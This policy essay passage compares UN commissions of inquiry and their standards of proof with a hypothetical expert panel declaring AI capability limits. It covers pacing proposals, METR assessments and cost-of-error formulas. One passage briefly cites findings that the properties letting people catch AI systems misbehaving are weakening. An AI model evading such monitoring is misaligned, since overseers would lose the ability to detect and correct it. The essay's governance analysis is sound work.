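The commission also published a paper on children in June 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to conclude" that Israeli attacks on children were part of a strategy to "destroy the future of the Palestinians in Gaza", GDN Online reported. Israel's foreign ministry called the paper a "libellous sham".

The commission's report of 26 October covered Israeli and Palestinian security forces. The commission accused Israel of extermination, torture, rape and persecution in the West Bank, and found that the authorities had "intended to collectively punish" civilians there for the Hamas attack. It also reported violence and repression of dissent by the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, and criticised the Authority's failure to investigate killings properly. Israel's mission in Geneva called for the commission's "immediate dissolution",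 according to The Korea Times' *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026).

The report came out a day before Israel's general election. The timing was probably less suspect than it looks, since the commission presents a report to the General Assembly every October. The charge of extermination is more open to challenge. Extermination legally requires killing on a large scale, and far fewer people have died in the West Bank than in Gaza. A court could accept that Israeli forces murdered civilians in the West Bank and still find that the killings did not amount to extermination.

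### Safeguards

The four problems need different remedies. To guide the selection of situations, a group of states led by Ireland proposed in 2016 that the Council use objective criteria, such as whether the High Commissioner or independent UN experts had called for action. Xinjiang would have had a strong claim to a debate under such criteria. But the criteria are voluntary, and governments can vote against a debate even when a situation clearly meets them. A rule that automatically put any OHCHR report of possible crimes against humanity on the agenda would be more effective.

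OHCHR's guidance says that the past statements or affiliations of a candidate for appointment should not create a perception of bias, but no independent body enforces this. The Council could publish candidates' relevant statements and paid work, then allow two weeks for objections, which a panel of retired judges would hear. A government that refused to cooperate with the inquiry could still object, because the process is meant to make the findings more reliable, not to reward cooperation.

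An inquiry can also include members chosen by the parties. After the flotilla raid of 2010, the Secretary-General set up a panel with one Israeli and one Turkish member, led by Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand. The Council's own mission had found Israel's naval blockade of Gaza unlawful, while Palmer's panel found it lawful. Both found that Israeli forces had used excessive force. Bias is a much less likely explanation for a finding shared by two such differently composed bodies. Their disagreement over the blockade shows that the choice of members can matter a great deal on a contested question of law.

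Publishing methods would help most with evidence. For each grave finding, a commission could state what kinds of sources it relied on, which alternative explanations it considered and what it could not examine. It could also ask an outside lawyer to argue the accused side's case before publication, particularly when that side refuses to take part. This would cost little and would probably have caught the gap on Nasser hospital.

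Justice Rapid Response, an organisation based in Geneva, already keeps a roster of trained investigators and sends them to UN inquiries at short notice. The International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' organisation, has proposed going further by creating a permanent investigative body, which would replace much of the ad hoc recruitment. Permanent staff would use the same methods in every country, making double standards easier to detect.

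A standing body still needs the power to start work. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which has existed since 1991, has fifteen members elected by states, but it generally needs the consent of the governments involved to investigate. It received its first assignment only in 2017, when the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked it to examine an explosion that had killed a paramedic in eastern Ukraine.

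## What follows a finding: vetoes, referrals and evidence-gathering mechanisms

A commission can recommend trials or sanctions, but a prosecutor, a government or the Security Council has to act on its findings. The commissions on Darfur, Syria and North Korea all pointed to the ICC as the right place for trials, but the Security Council referred only Darfur.

The ICC can normally investigate only crimes committed in a member state or by a member state's national. Sudan, Syria and North Korea had not joined, so the Court needed a referral from the Security Council. A referral requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a debate, or in the General Assembly.

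| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer Darfur to the ICC, 31 March 2005 | 11 | 0 | 4 | Referred |
| Refer Syria to the ICC, 22 May 2014 | 13 | 2 | 0 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| General Assembly resolution on North Korea, 18 December 2014 | 116 | 20 | 53 | Encouraged the Council to act |
| Put North Korea's abuses on the Council's agenda, 22 December 2014 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Debate only |
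| Debate them again, 10 December 2015 | 9 | 4 | 2 | Debate only |

### Darfur: a referral within two months

The Security Council, which had requested the Darfur inquiry, referred the situation to the ICC two months after receiving the report. The governments that abstained explained why at the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005). The United States had already concluded that genocide had occurred in Darfur, which went further than the commission's findings, but it abstained because it rejects the ICC's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states. China preferred trials in Sudanese courts, and Algeria wanted the African Union to take charge. None of the three questioned the commission's evidence.

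The resolution referring Darfur to the ICC included concessions. It exempted foreign personnel serving in Sudan from the Court's jurisdiction if their countries, such as the United States, were not members, and it left the Court's members and voluntary donors to pay the costs. It also required Sudan to cooperate, but Omar al-Bashir remained president until 2019 despite two ICC warrants for his arrest. The Court's first conviction over Darfur, of the militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, came in October 2025, more than twenty years after the referral.

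### Syria: a veto against thirteen votes

By 2014 the case for referring Syria to the ICC was at least as well documented. In February 2013 the Syria commission had named the ICC as the appropriate court. That December, Navi Pillay, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, said the commission's evidence indicated responsibility "at the highest level of government, including the head of state", as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect recalled after the veto. More than 60 states sponsored the draft resolution, which would have let the Court investigate all sides.

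At the UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014), Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, gave mostly political reasons for voting against referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. He said that peace had to come first, that referring Libya in 2011 had "added fuel to the flames", and that Western governments were trying to prepare the ground for military intervention. He also pointed out that the United States wanted a referral while insisting on an exemption for its own citizens. China objected to overriding a state's control of its own courts.

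Churkin's only objection about evidence concerned the "Caesar" report, not the commission. The report analyzed some 55,000 photographs of dead detainees, reportedly supplied by a Syrian military police photographer code-named Caesar. Churkin called its information unconfirmed and its sources unverifiable. A forensic expert later presented an analysis of the photographs in Koblenz, Germany, at the trial of Anwar R., a former Syrian intelligence officer. The court convicted him of crimes against humanity in January 2022, so the photographs became part of a case that met the criminal standard of proof.

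### North Korea: a debate and no referral

The General Assembly sent the North Korea commission's report to the Security Council and encouraged it to "take appropriate action to ensure accountability", according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* in The Procedure of the UN Security Council. Four days later the Council voted to put North Korea's human rights situation on its agenda. A senior UN official told the meeting that the Council had rarely seen "such an extensive charge-sheet of international crimes", the United Nations reported. China and Russia opposed even holding the discussion, and nobody put a referral to a vote.

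The following year the majority for a debate fell to nine, the minimum, as Security Council Report's *S/PV.7575* records. The drop came from a change in the Council's membership. Angola and Venezuela, which had joined that January, cast the two additional votes against, and no country that sat on the Council in both years changed its vote. Shin Dong-hyuk had changed his story between the two votes, but there is no sign in the voting that anyone had lost confidence in the findings.

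### Collecting evidence for a court that may not exist yet

After the veto of the Syria referral, its supporters turned to the General Assembly, which cannot refer a case to the ICC but can create a body to prepare evidence for any court that might later have jurisdiction. In December 2016 it created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) for Syria. In September 2018 the Human Rights Council created a similar body for Myanmar, the IIMM, on the recommendation of the fact-finding mission. The mission later handed its own material to the IIMM.

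A commission writes for governments and the public, whereas a mechanism works mainly for prosecutors and judges. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar must focus on the individuals "most responsible" for serious crimes. It can publish an analysis, but its main product is a case file that connects a suspect to a crime. If a monastery were bombed, a commission might stop once it had identified the air force as responsible, but a case file would also have to identify the unit, the airbase and the chain of command, and include evidence of what each commander knew.

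Case files need kinds of evidence that commissions seldom collect. Koumjian's (2026) *Statement at the 63rd Regular Session of the Human Rights Council* lists information on bank transactions and weapons supply chains among the mechanism's holdings. Such records can identify people who financed or profited from a crime without being near it.

A mechanism also has to document the chain of custody, the record of who obtained an item and who has handled it since. A commission needs to be satisfied that a video is genuine, but a prosecutor may have to prove in court, years later, where it came from, against a defence lawyer who says someone altered it. IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026) describes staff obtaining information about the origin of material already in the mechanism's collection, because courts would otherwise have difficulty using that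 material.

Prosecutors cannot search these collections freely. When one asks for help, the mechanism looks for relevant material and then checks several conditions, which IIMM's *Bulletin Issue 17* (2026) sets out:

- The witness or other source must have consented to this use of the information.
- The authority receiving it must be able to keep it confidential and protect witnesses.
- The proceedings must respect international human rights standards.
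- The authority must not impose the death penalty.

Even then, the mechanism may remove names, or withhold an item if sharing it would put someone at risk. For the ICJ case, witnesses had to agree to let Myanmar's authorities see their evidence too.

These conditions protect people, but they can keep evidence from the courts closest to the crimes. IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* (2026) reports that Syria's new authorities had arrested thousands of alleged perpetrators by April 2026. Yet Syrian law still allowed the death penalty and did not expressly cover the full range of international crimes. The mechanism can share more evidence with prosecutors in Germany than with those in Syria, at least until Syria changes its law.

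### The ICC's partial route into Myanmar

Myanmar has not joined the ICC either, but Bangladesh has. In September 2018 the Court's judges held that deportation can take place in two countries, because the victims have to cross a border. Soldiers forced the Rohingya out of their homes in Myanmar, but the crime was complete only when the Rohingya entered Bangladesh. That gave the ICC jurisdiction without a Security Council vote, and the Court's judges authorised an investigation in November 2019. Shortly before, Myanmar's representative had told the UN General Assembly that the prosecutor's efforts were "illegitimate".

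The ICC ruling covers deportation and other crimes committed partly in Bangladesh, but not a massacre that took place entirely in Myanmar. So the prosecutor's request for a warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, announced in November 2024, alleged deportation and persecution but not genocide.

No one outside the Court can be sure what happened to that request. After the announcement, the judges changed their rules to keep warrant applications secret unless they decide otherwise, as the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar explains. Secrecy may make a suspect easier to catch, but it helps little when he already knows that the prosecutor wants to arrest him.

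### National trials

Some countries let their courts try grave international crimes committed abroad, a principle called universal jurisdiction. Most require some connection, such as a suspect or victim in the country. Universal jurisdiction has worked better for Syria than for Myanmar, partly because many Syrians, including some perpetrators, moved to Europe.

The IIIM lists convictions it supported in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. They include Sweden's first convictions for genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority that the Islamic State group attacked, and France's conviction of a member of the rebel Army of Islam for war crimes. The IIIM also contributed to French arrest warrants for Assad and other senior officials. But Assad fled to Russia in 2024, and most of the people European courts have tried had come within reach of the police.

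In July 2026, the IIMM listed complaints or investigations concerning Myanmar in eight countries. Argentina and the United Kingdom were investigating. Germany's federal prosecutor had rejected a complaint in 2023, and the Australian police had rejected another in June 2026. Authorities in Indonesia, the Philippines, Timor-Leste and Türkiye had given no public response. The Indonesian complaint, filed in April 2026, asked the country's attorney general to start a prosecution. One of the people behind it was Marzuki Darusman, an Indonesian who had chaired the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar when it called for prosecutions in 2018.

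Argentina has gone furthest. In February 2025 a court there ordered the arrest of Min Aung Hlaing and 24 others so they could testify in the investigation. The judge had used evidence from the mechanism, according to ND-Burma's *Myanmar Mechanism advances its identification of perpetrators*. These orders are of little use while the suspects stay in Myanmar or in countries that will not arrest them.

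### Sanctions

Governments can impose sanctions, such as freezing bank accounts or refusing visas, without a trial and on evidence of their own choosing. The United States sanctioned Kim Jong-un for human rights abuses in 2016 and barred Min Aung Hlaing from entering the country in 2019, both after a UN inquiry had reported. But governments do not always wait for a UN finding. The United States sanctioned 271 employees of a Syrian weapons research centre less than three weeks after the Khan Shaykhun attack, months before the Syria commission blamed Syrian forces for it.

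Findings can still be linked directly to sanctions. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar may share material with officials investigating sanctions violations if this serves justice or could deter further crimes. For example, a war crimes investigator who traces a purchase of aircraft parts may also identify a company that is breaking an embargo. UN sanctions bind every member state, but the Security Council must adopt them, and any permanent member can veto them.

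### What the mechanisms hold and what they have lost

Both mechanisms are in greater demand than ever and have less money to meet it.

| | IIIM (Syria) | IIMM (Myanmar) |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Crimes since March 2011 | Crimes since 2011 |
| Help to courts and prosecutors | 544 requests from 17 jurisdictions by January 2026 | 146 packages of evidence and analysis shared by July 2026 |
| Activity in the latest reporting year | 107 new requests; work on 179 in all | 27 packages, containing 6,626 items |
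| Cuts to the regular UN budget or posts in 2026 | Proposed budget down 14.5 per cent, including 12 posts | 20 per cent of posts |

The Syrian requests concerned 362 separate investigations and prosecutions, and the mechanism had helped with 259 of them, or about 72 per cent. The Myanmar mechanism had also collected 756 witness statements and interview notes. These figures measure activity and are a poor guide to results. A package can contain one document or thousands, and neither mechanism can easily show that a court would have acquitted someone without its help.

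The IIIM has refused requests for witness interviews and analysis, narrowed its searches and taken longer to reply. Its estimated shortfall for 2026 was $7.5 million, of which $3.5 million was for a possible presence in Syria. Syria was at last open to investigators, but the IIIM could not afford to take full advantage. It was also still waiting for permission to open an office in Damascus, which it had requested in May 2025.

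The UN's cash shortage at one point left the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar with only 73 per cent of its $15 million annual budget, according to DVB, a Burmese news organisation. By July 2026, voluntary contributions paid for half as many of its staff as in 2025. The only donor to its projects on witness protection and Burmese-language evidence had stopped funding them, the mechanism reported. It had also lost specialists in sexual violence and crimes against children, and its other investigators now cover those subjects.

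The UN's financial crisis has also hurt commissions of inquiry. ISHR, a Geneva human rights organisation, says in its compilation *UN financial crisis* (2026) that the commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel could not produce reports that the Human Rights Council had requested on arms transfers to Israel and on settlements, and that the mandates for those reports expired. A new mechanism for Afghanistan asked for 14 new posts and received 10.

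Accused governments have noticed the cash crisis. In *Myanmar's observations on draft resolution A/HRC/61/L.24/Rev.1* (2026), the country's Permanent Mission in Geneva cited it as a reason for the "total elimination" of the UN's mechanisms on Myanmar.

### Would a higher standard of proof have changed anything?

The record of referrals gives little reason to think that a stronger standard of proof makes the Security Council more likely to refer a situation to the International Criminal Court. The Council referred Darfur after a commission applied a test of reasonable suspicion, but it did not refer Syria or North Korea, where the commissions used the stronger test of "reasonable grounds to believe". Russia voted for the Darfur referral and against the Syrian one.

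The Human Rights Council created its commission on Libya on 25 February 2011, and the Security Council unanimously referred the situation in Libya to the ICC the next day. The commission adopted the balance of probabilities, a higher standard than most commissions use, but the Security Council voted before the commission had interviewed anyone.

The reasons diplomats give in public may not be their real ones. A government protecting an ally may prefer to talk about peace negotiations, and if it no longer could, it might attack the evidence instead. Russia attacked the evidence of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, criticising its methods at length. But Russia first vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism reported on Khan Shaykhun, so better proof in the report could not have affected that vote.

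A higher standard of proof might have given findings more influence on governments without a firm position, such as the 53 that abstained on North Korea in the General Assembly. It would also have made findings harder to dismiss and the veto more embarrassing to use. But embarrassment has not been enough so far to stop its use. France proposed years ago that permanent members stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocities, and Russia, China and the United States have not agreed.

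Proof matters much more once a case targets a particular person. The Syrian mechanism has paused its case file on chemical and conventional attacks in 2017, the year of the Khan Shaykhun attack. To continue, it needs government archives, witnesses inside Syria and more material from the OPCW's fact-finding mission. The file is stalled for lack of evidence, despite everything the commission and the Joint Investigative Mechanism established about responsibility for that attack. A higher standard would not have given the commission any more access to the archives, and might have led it to publish less.

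Many failures have both political and evidentiary causes. The Myanmar authorities have not answered any of the more than two dozen requests for information or access from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, and that political decision leaves a gap in the evidence. Budget cuts can also leave gaps. If the UN does not pay someone to interview rape survivors in 2026, a prosecutor in 2036 may have to drop a rape charge for lack of proof, and the failure will appear to result from weak evidence rather than a budget cut.

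The ICJ's binding judgment against Myanmar is the best test of what stronger proof can achieve, since the judges had to be fully convinced. The judgment may help national prosecutors. In *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar expected that a finding of genocide would not settle any individual's guilt but could be persuasive evidence about the crimes as a whole. The council also expected that other states would have a duty not to help maintain the situation, which could affect sales of weapons and jet fuel. But each government decides for itself whether to stop those sales. If Myanmar ignores the judgment, The Gambia can ask the Security Council to enforce it under the UN Charter, but China and Russia could veto that too.

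## Whether such findings could support a declaration about AI capabilities

Suppose governments agreed by treaty to halt some kinds of AI training once a system reached a specified level of ability, such as doing most AI research without human help. Someone would have to declare that a system had reached that level. A panel of independent experts could do this, but like a UN commission, it might have no power to compel evidence. Could it make the declaration using the "reasonable grounds to believe" standard?

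Whether such findings could support a declaration about AI capabilities depends on what the declaration would trigger. Governments can ignore a commission's findings, and a veto can block action by the Security Council. A treaty could avoid this by requiring work to halt automatically once experts declared that an AI system had reached a capability limit. But the experts would then be stopping very expensive work under a standard of proof that may not require them to think it more likely than not that the system had reached the limit.

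### Proposals for limits based on capability

No such treaty exists, but AI companies have begun to propose limits of this kind. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. The limits could loosen over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

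Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but the limit cannot stop anyone until it has a number and someone to judge compliance.

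OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it faced eight equally likely next words. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss because pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing for using the measure to compare developers. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, so each would make the finding about itself.

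Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, which can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), so a limit based only on loss would have treated them as equals.

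Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation. In June he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's) and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Because the wait starts when training ends, nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous, only whether it is more capable than earlier ones.

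The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes closer to a capability declaration. It defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level", so someone must judge whether a system exceeds that level.

The European Union's AI Act already has some of these features. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission if it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions or poses a serious risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to respond by evaluating the model, restricting its sale in Europe or fining the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

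| Scheme | What triggers it | Who makes the finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | Perplexity and the ability to monitor models | Not specified |
| Pachocki's version | Loss and other measurements | Each company |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model that advances the frontier | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities | The Commission, sometimes after an expert alert |

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. His objection applies to both schemes in which a company judges its own models. A company loses money if it finds it has reached a limit, so it has a reason to keep looking for a different answer.

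### How the task differs from a commission's

A commission usually investigates something that has already happened. Soldiers either burned a village in 2017 or did not, and the answer stays the same however long the inquiry takes. AI abilities change while experts study them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how long a task, in skilled human working time, an AI system can complete half the time. They work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Over a year-long inquiry, it would grow about tenfold:

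2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

A panel would therefore have to report within weeks and say exactly which system it had tested and when. Governments would probably also want a warning before any system reached the limit, but "reasonable grounds" is an awkward standard for such a forecast because the event has not occurred yet.

The panel's evidence would be better in one important respect, because a second team can rerun an AI test and compare the results, while a commission often relies on refugees whose names it cannot publish. If a system completes a difficult task under controlled conditions, that is strong evidence that it can do the task. Even a hundred failures can be weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

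Rerunning a test does not correct a flaw in it. If a system's training data included the answers, every team that runs the test will get the same misleading score, much as several witnesses can repeat one false rumour. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because these measure how well its models predict the company's own code, which outsiders cannot use. A shared limit would need a shared set of test material that no developer had seen.

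The test also has to match the ability named in the treaty. METR found rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but much weaker results on tasks that require judgment. METR staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the treaty's limit were the ability to do AI research independently, a panel that used only coding tests might declare too early that AI had reached it.

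Access would be a problem in both settings. When a government closes its border, a commission can still interview people who fled and study satellite images. An unreleased AI model leaves much less evidence outside the company that built it. But companies are subject to national law, and a government can require them to admit inspectors. The EU's powers show that this is possible, though it is uncertain how far they cover unreleased models, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale.

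METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest existing example of such an investigation. METR had extensive access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which is more than readers learn from many UN reports. Still, readers cannot check the reasoning. An official panel would need to let at least one other group of cleared experts see the full evidence.

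The consequences also differ. A commission's finding usually leads to further investigation, and a court can reject it years later. An automatic halt would cause losses from its first day, and a court that overturned it a year later could not restore the developer's lost time. A mistaken decision not to halt could be just as hard to undo if the system then caused serious harm.

### A threshold already in dispute

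One company has already set a threshold that resembles a treaty limit. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to determine whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this requires overall progress, actual or expected by the company, to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other resources.

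Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI probably explained most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

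This case tests what "reasonable grounds" would mean in practice. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the limit. If the two comparison periods were equivalent, which they may not be, the probability that Anthropic had crossed the limit would be about 50 per cent. A panel could reasonably say it had grounds to believe that Anthropic had crossed it, but not that this was highly probable. Under the balance of probabilities, a small change in method could reverse the result. METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the unpublished evidence.

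The definition of a limit can also contain its own standard of proof. In Anthropic's policy, the word "plausibly" sets a low standard for showing what caused the acceleration, and the word "expect" lets a forecast count. If negotiators wrote "plausibly" into a definition, they could undo the standard they had chosen for the panel, whether that was reasonable grounds or clear and convincing evidence.

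### The case for acting on reasonable grounds

The main argument for a low standard is precaution. If a system beyond human control could cause permanent harm, waiting for near certainty might mean acting too late. Courts already accept this in other settings. The ICJ, for example, ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya years before it decided whether there had been genocide. But the need for precaution does not determine how drastic the response should be. A halt could also delay medical advances, one reason Amodei gives for opposing a pause.

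A halt is also easier to reverse than many other government decisions, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it later. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after a safety incident, "at a real competitive cost". Parekh reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

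Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a country could stop and then have to resume from a worse position. This objection is serious for a long halt, during which staff may leave and rivals may catch up, but weaker for a pause of a few weeks, especially if every leading developer has to follow the same rule.

Developers hold most of the evidence, so a high standard of proof could reward a company for hiding it, just as it could reward a government for closing its border to investigators. A better solution than lowering the standard is to require access and keep a pause in place until the developer grants it. The panel could then act against concealment without claiming to know what the hidden system can do.

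### The case against

A wrongful halt could cost a developer billions and damage trust in the panel, making governments slower to act on a later, correct warning. The counterargument is that wrongly failing to halt also does harm, possibly much more.

Rivalry between states is a harder problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Though they disagree about what to do, both give reasons to doubt a halt that binds only one country. China and the United States have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but a much smaller step than agreeing to admit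 inspectors.

The last objection is that experts disagree on how to measure capability. The o3 example shows how badly a single number can mislead. A panel could reduce this problem by requiring agreement between several kinds of evidence, including tests of finished models, loss figures and records of how much research AI was doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the amount of research AI does, along with measures of human oversight and of how companies use their computing power.

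OpenAI's proposal would tie its first limit to whether people can still monitor AI systems, so a panel would have to assess the safeguards as well as the system's abilities. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help people catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected. The panel should report its findings on safeguards and abilities separately, because the evidence for each could differ greatly in strength.

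### Setting the threshold by the cost of error

A simple formula shows how much proof a halt needs. Let p be the probability that a system has reached the limit, C1 the cost of a wrongful halt, and C2 the cost of a wrongful failure to halt. The expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C1, because the halt is a mistake only if the system has not reached the limit. The expected cost of carrying on is p × C2. Halting is the cheaper choice when:

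p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful halt costs 1 and a wrongful failure to halt costs 4, the threshold is:

1 / (1 + 4) = 20 per cent

If the costs are the other way round, it is:

4 / (4 + 1) = 80 per cent

If "reasonable grounds" means a probability of about 45 per cent, as American practice suggests, it is more than enough in the first case but far too little in the second. At that probability, a halt is justified only if wrongly failing to halt would do at least 1.2 times as much harm as wrongly halting.

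Experts can estimate p, but they have no special authority to decide how bad each kind of error would be, which depends on how people value safety, medical progress, national power and the interests of future generations. Governments should therefore set the threshold for p in the treaty, before they know whose system will reach the limit first. The panel would then report how confident it was. If it also set the threshold, a government that disliked the result could fairly accuse it of making policy.

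The formula gives an extreme threshold when one error is far worse than the other. If missing the limit would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful halt, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and almost any suspicion would be enough. A government that believed this would have little reason to wait for a declaration. Lifland, for example, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate with China.

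Rivalry changes the calculation too. Suppose a halt would prevent only half of the harm because another country would carry on. With costs of 1 and 4, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent:

1 / (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 33 per cent

If the halt would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. A halt under an agreement that covers more developers would prevent more of the harm, so weaker evidence can justify it.

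### A graded response

The formula allows only two choices, a full halt or no action. A treaty could instead permit an inspection or a short pause on reasonable grounds, and require more proof for a longer halt. The EU's expert alerts already work somewhat like this, since a suspicion can lead to an evaluation but does not itself restrict the model.

To see whether this helps, suppose a panel is 45 per cent confident that a system has reached the limit. An inspection would be positive 90 per cent of the time if the system had reached it, and 15 per cent of the time if it had not. A positive result would raise the panel's confidence to about 83 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to about 9 per cent. The table compares the expected loss from four responses, assuming that a positive inspection leads to a year-long halt and that the loss from a 60-day pause is 60/365 of the loss from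 a year-long one.

| Cost of a wrongful year-long halt / of a missed limit | Carry on | Halt for a year at once | Inspect without a pause | Inspect during a 60-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 4 / 4 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 4 / 1 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

These figures are illustrative, but an inspection is the best response in all three cases, even for a government that worries much more about wrongful halts than about missing the limit. Reasonable grounds are therefore a sensible standard for opening an inspection.

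A pause is harder to justify. The inspection column leaves out any harm during the 60 days. With costs of 1 and 4, a pause is worth adding if at least 5 per cent of the total harm would otherwise occur or become unavoidable in that time. With equal costs the threshold is 20 per cent, and with costs of 4 and 1 it is 80 per cent. Before ordering a pause, the panel should therefore need reasonable grounds to believe both that the system has reached the limit and that waiting for the inspection would be dangerous.

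The right length is also uncertain. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. For an inspection, 14 days might be enough to rerun existing tests but probably not to design new ones. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would be more realistic, ending earlier if the inspectors finish.

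A halt of several months or more should require clear and convincing evidence that the system has reached the limit. Before it begins, a second team should repeat the main tests, and the developer should have a chance to answer the findings. The panel should also explain which other interpretations it considered and what evidence it could not examine.

A separate group of experts should then review the decision, and the halt should end after six months unless the panel renews it. The UN had no procedure for reconsidering its Gaza report when the mission's chair changed his mind. A capability panel would need one from the start, because new tests could change its findings within weeks. Reviewers should be able to lift a halt if the evidence weakens, or extend it to similar systems if the evidence strengthens.

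An inspection may also leave the panel only 60 per cent confident in its finding, which is not enough to justify a long halt but still warrants some action. The developer could then resume training with embedded evaluators and new tests at fixed intervals. This might continue for some time, and companies would complain about the cost, but it would be much cheaper than halting every system that produces an unclear result.

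The design would work least well against a secret government project. Large purchases of computer chips and heavy electricity use might give the panel reasonable grounds to ask for an inspection, but the panel could not tell from them what the system can do. If the government refused the inspection, the other states would have to decide whether to keep their own developers under the treaty's limits, and the panel's standard of proof would be of little help.
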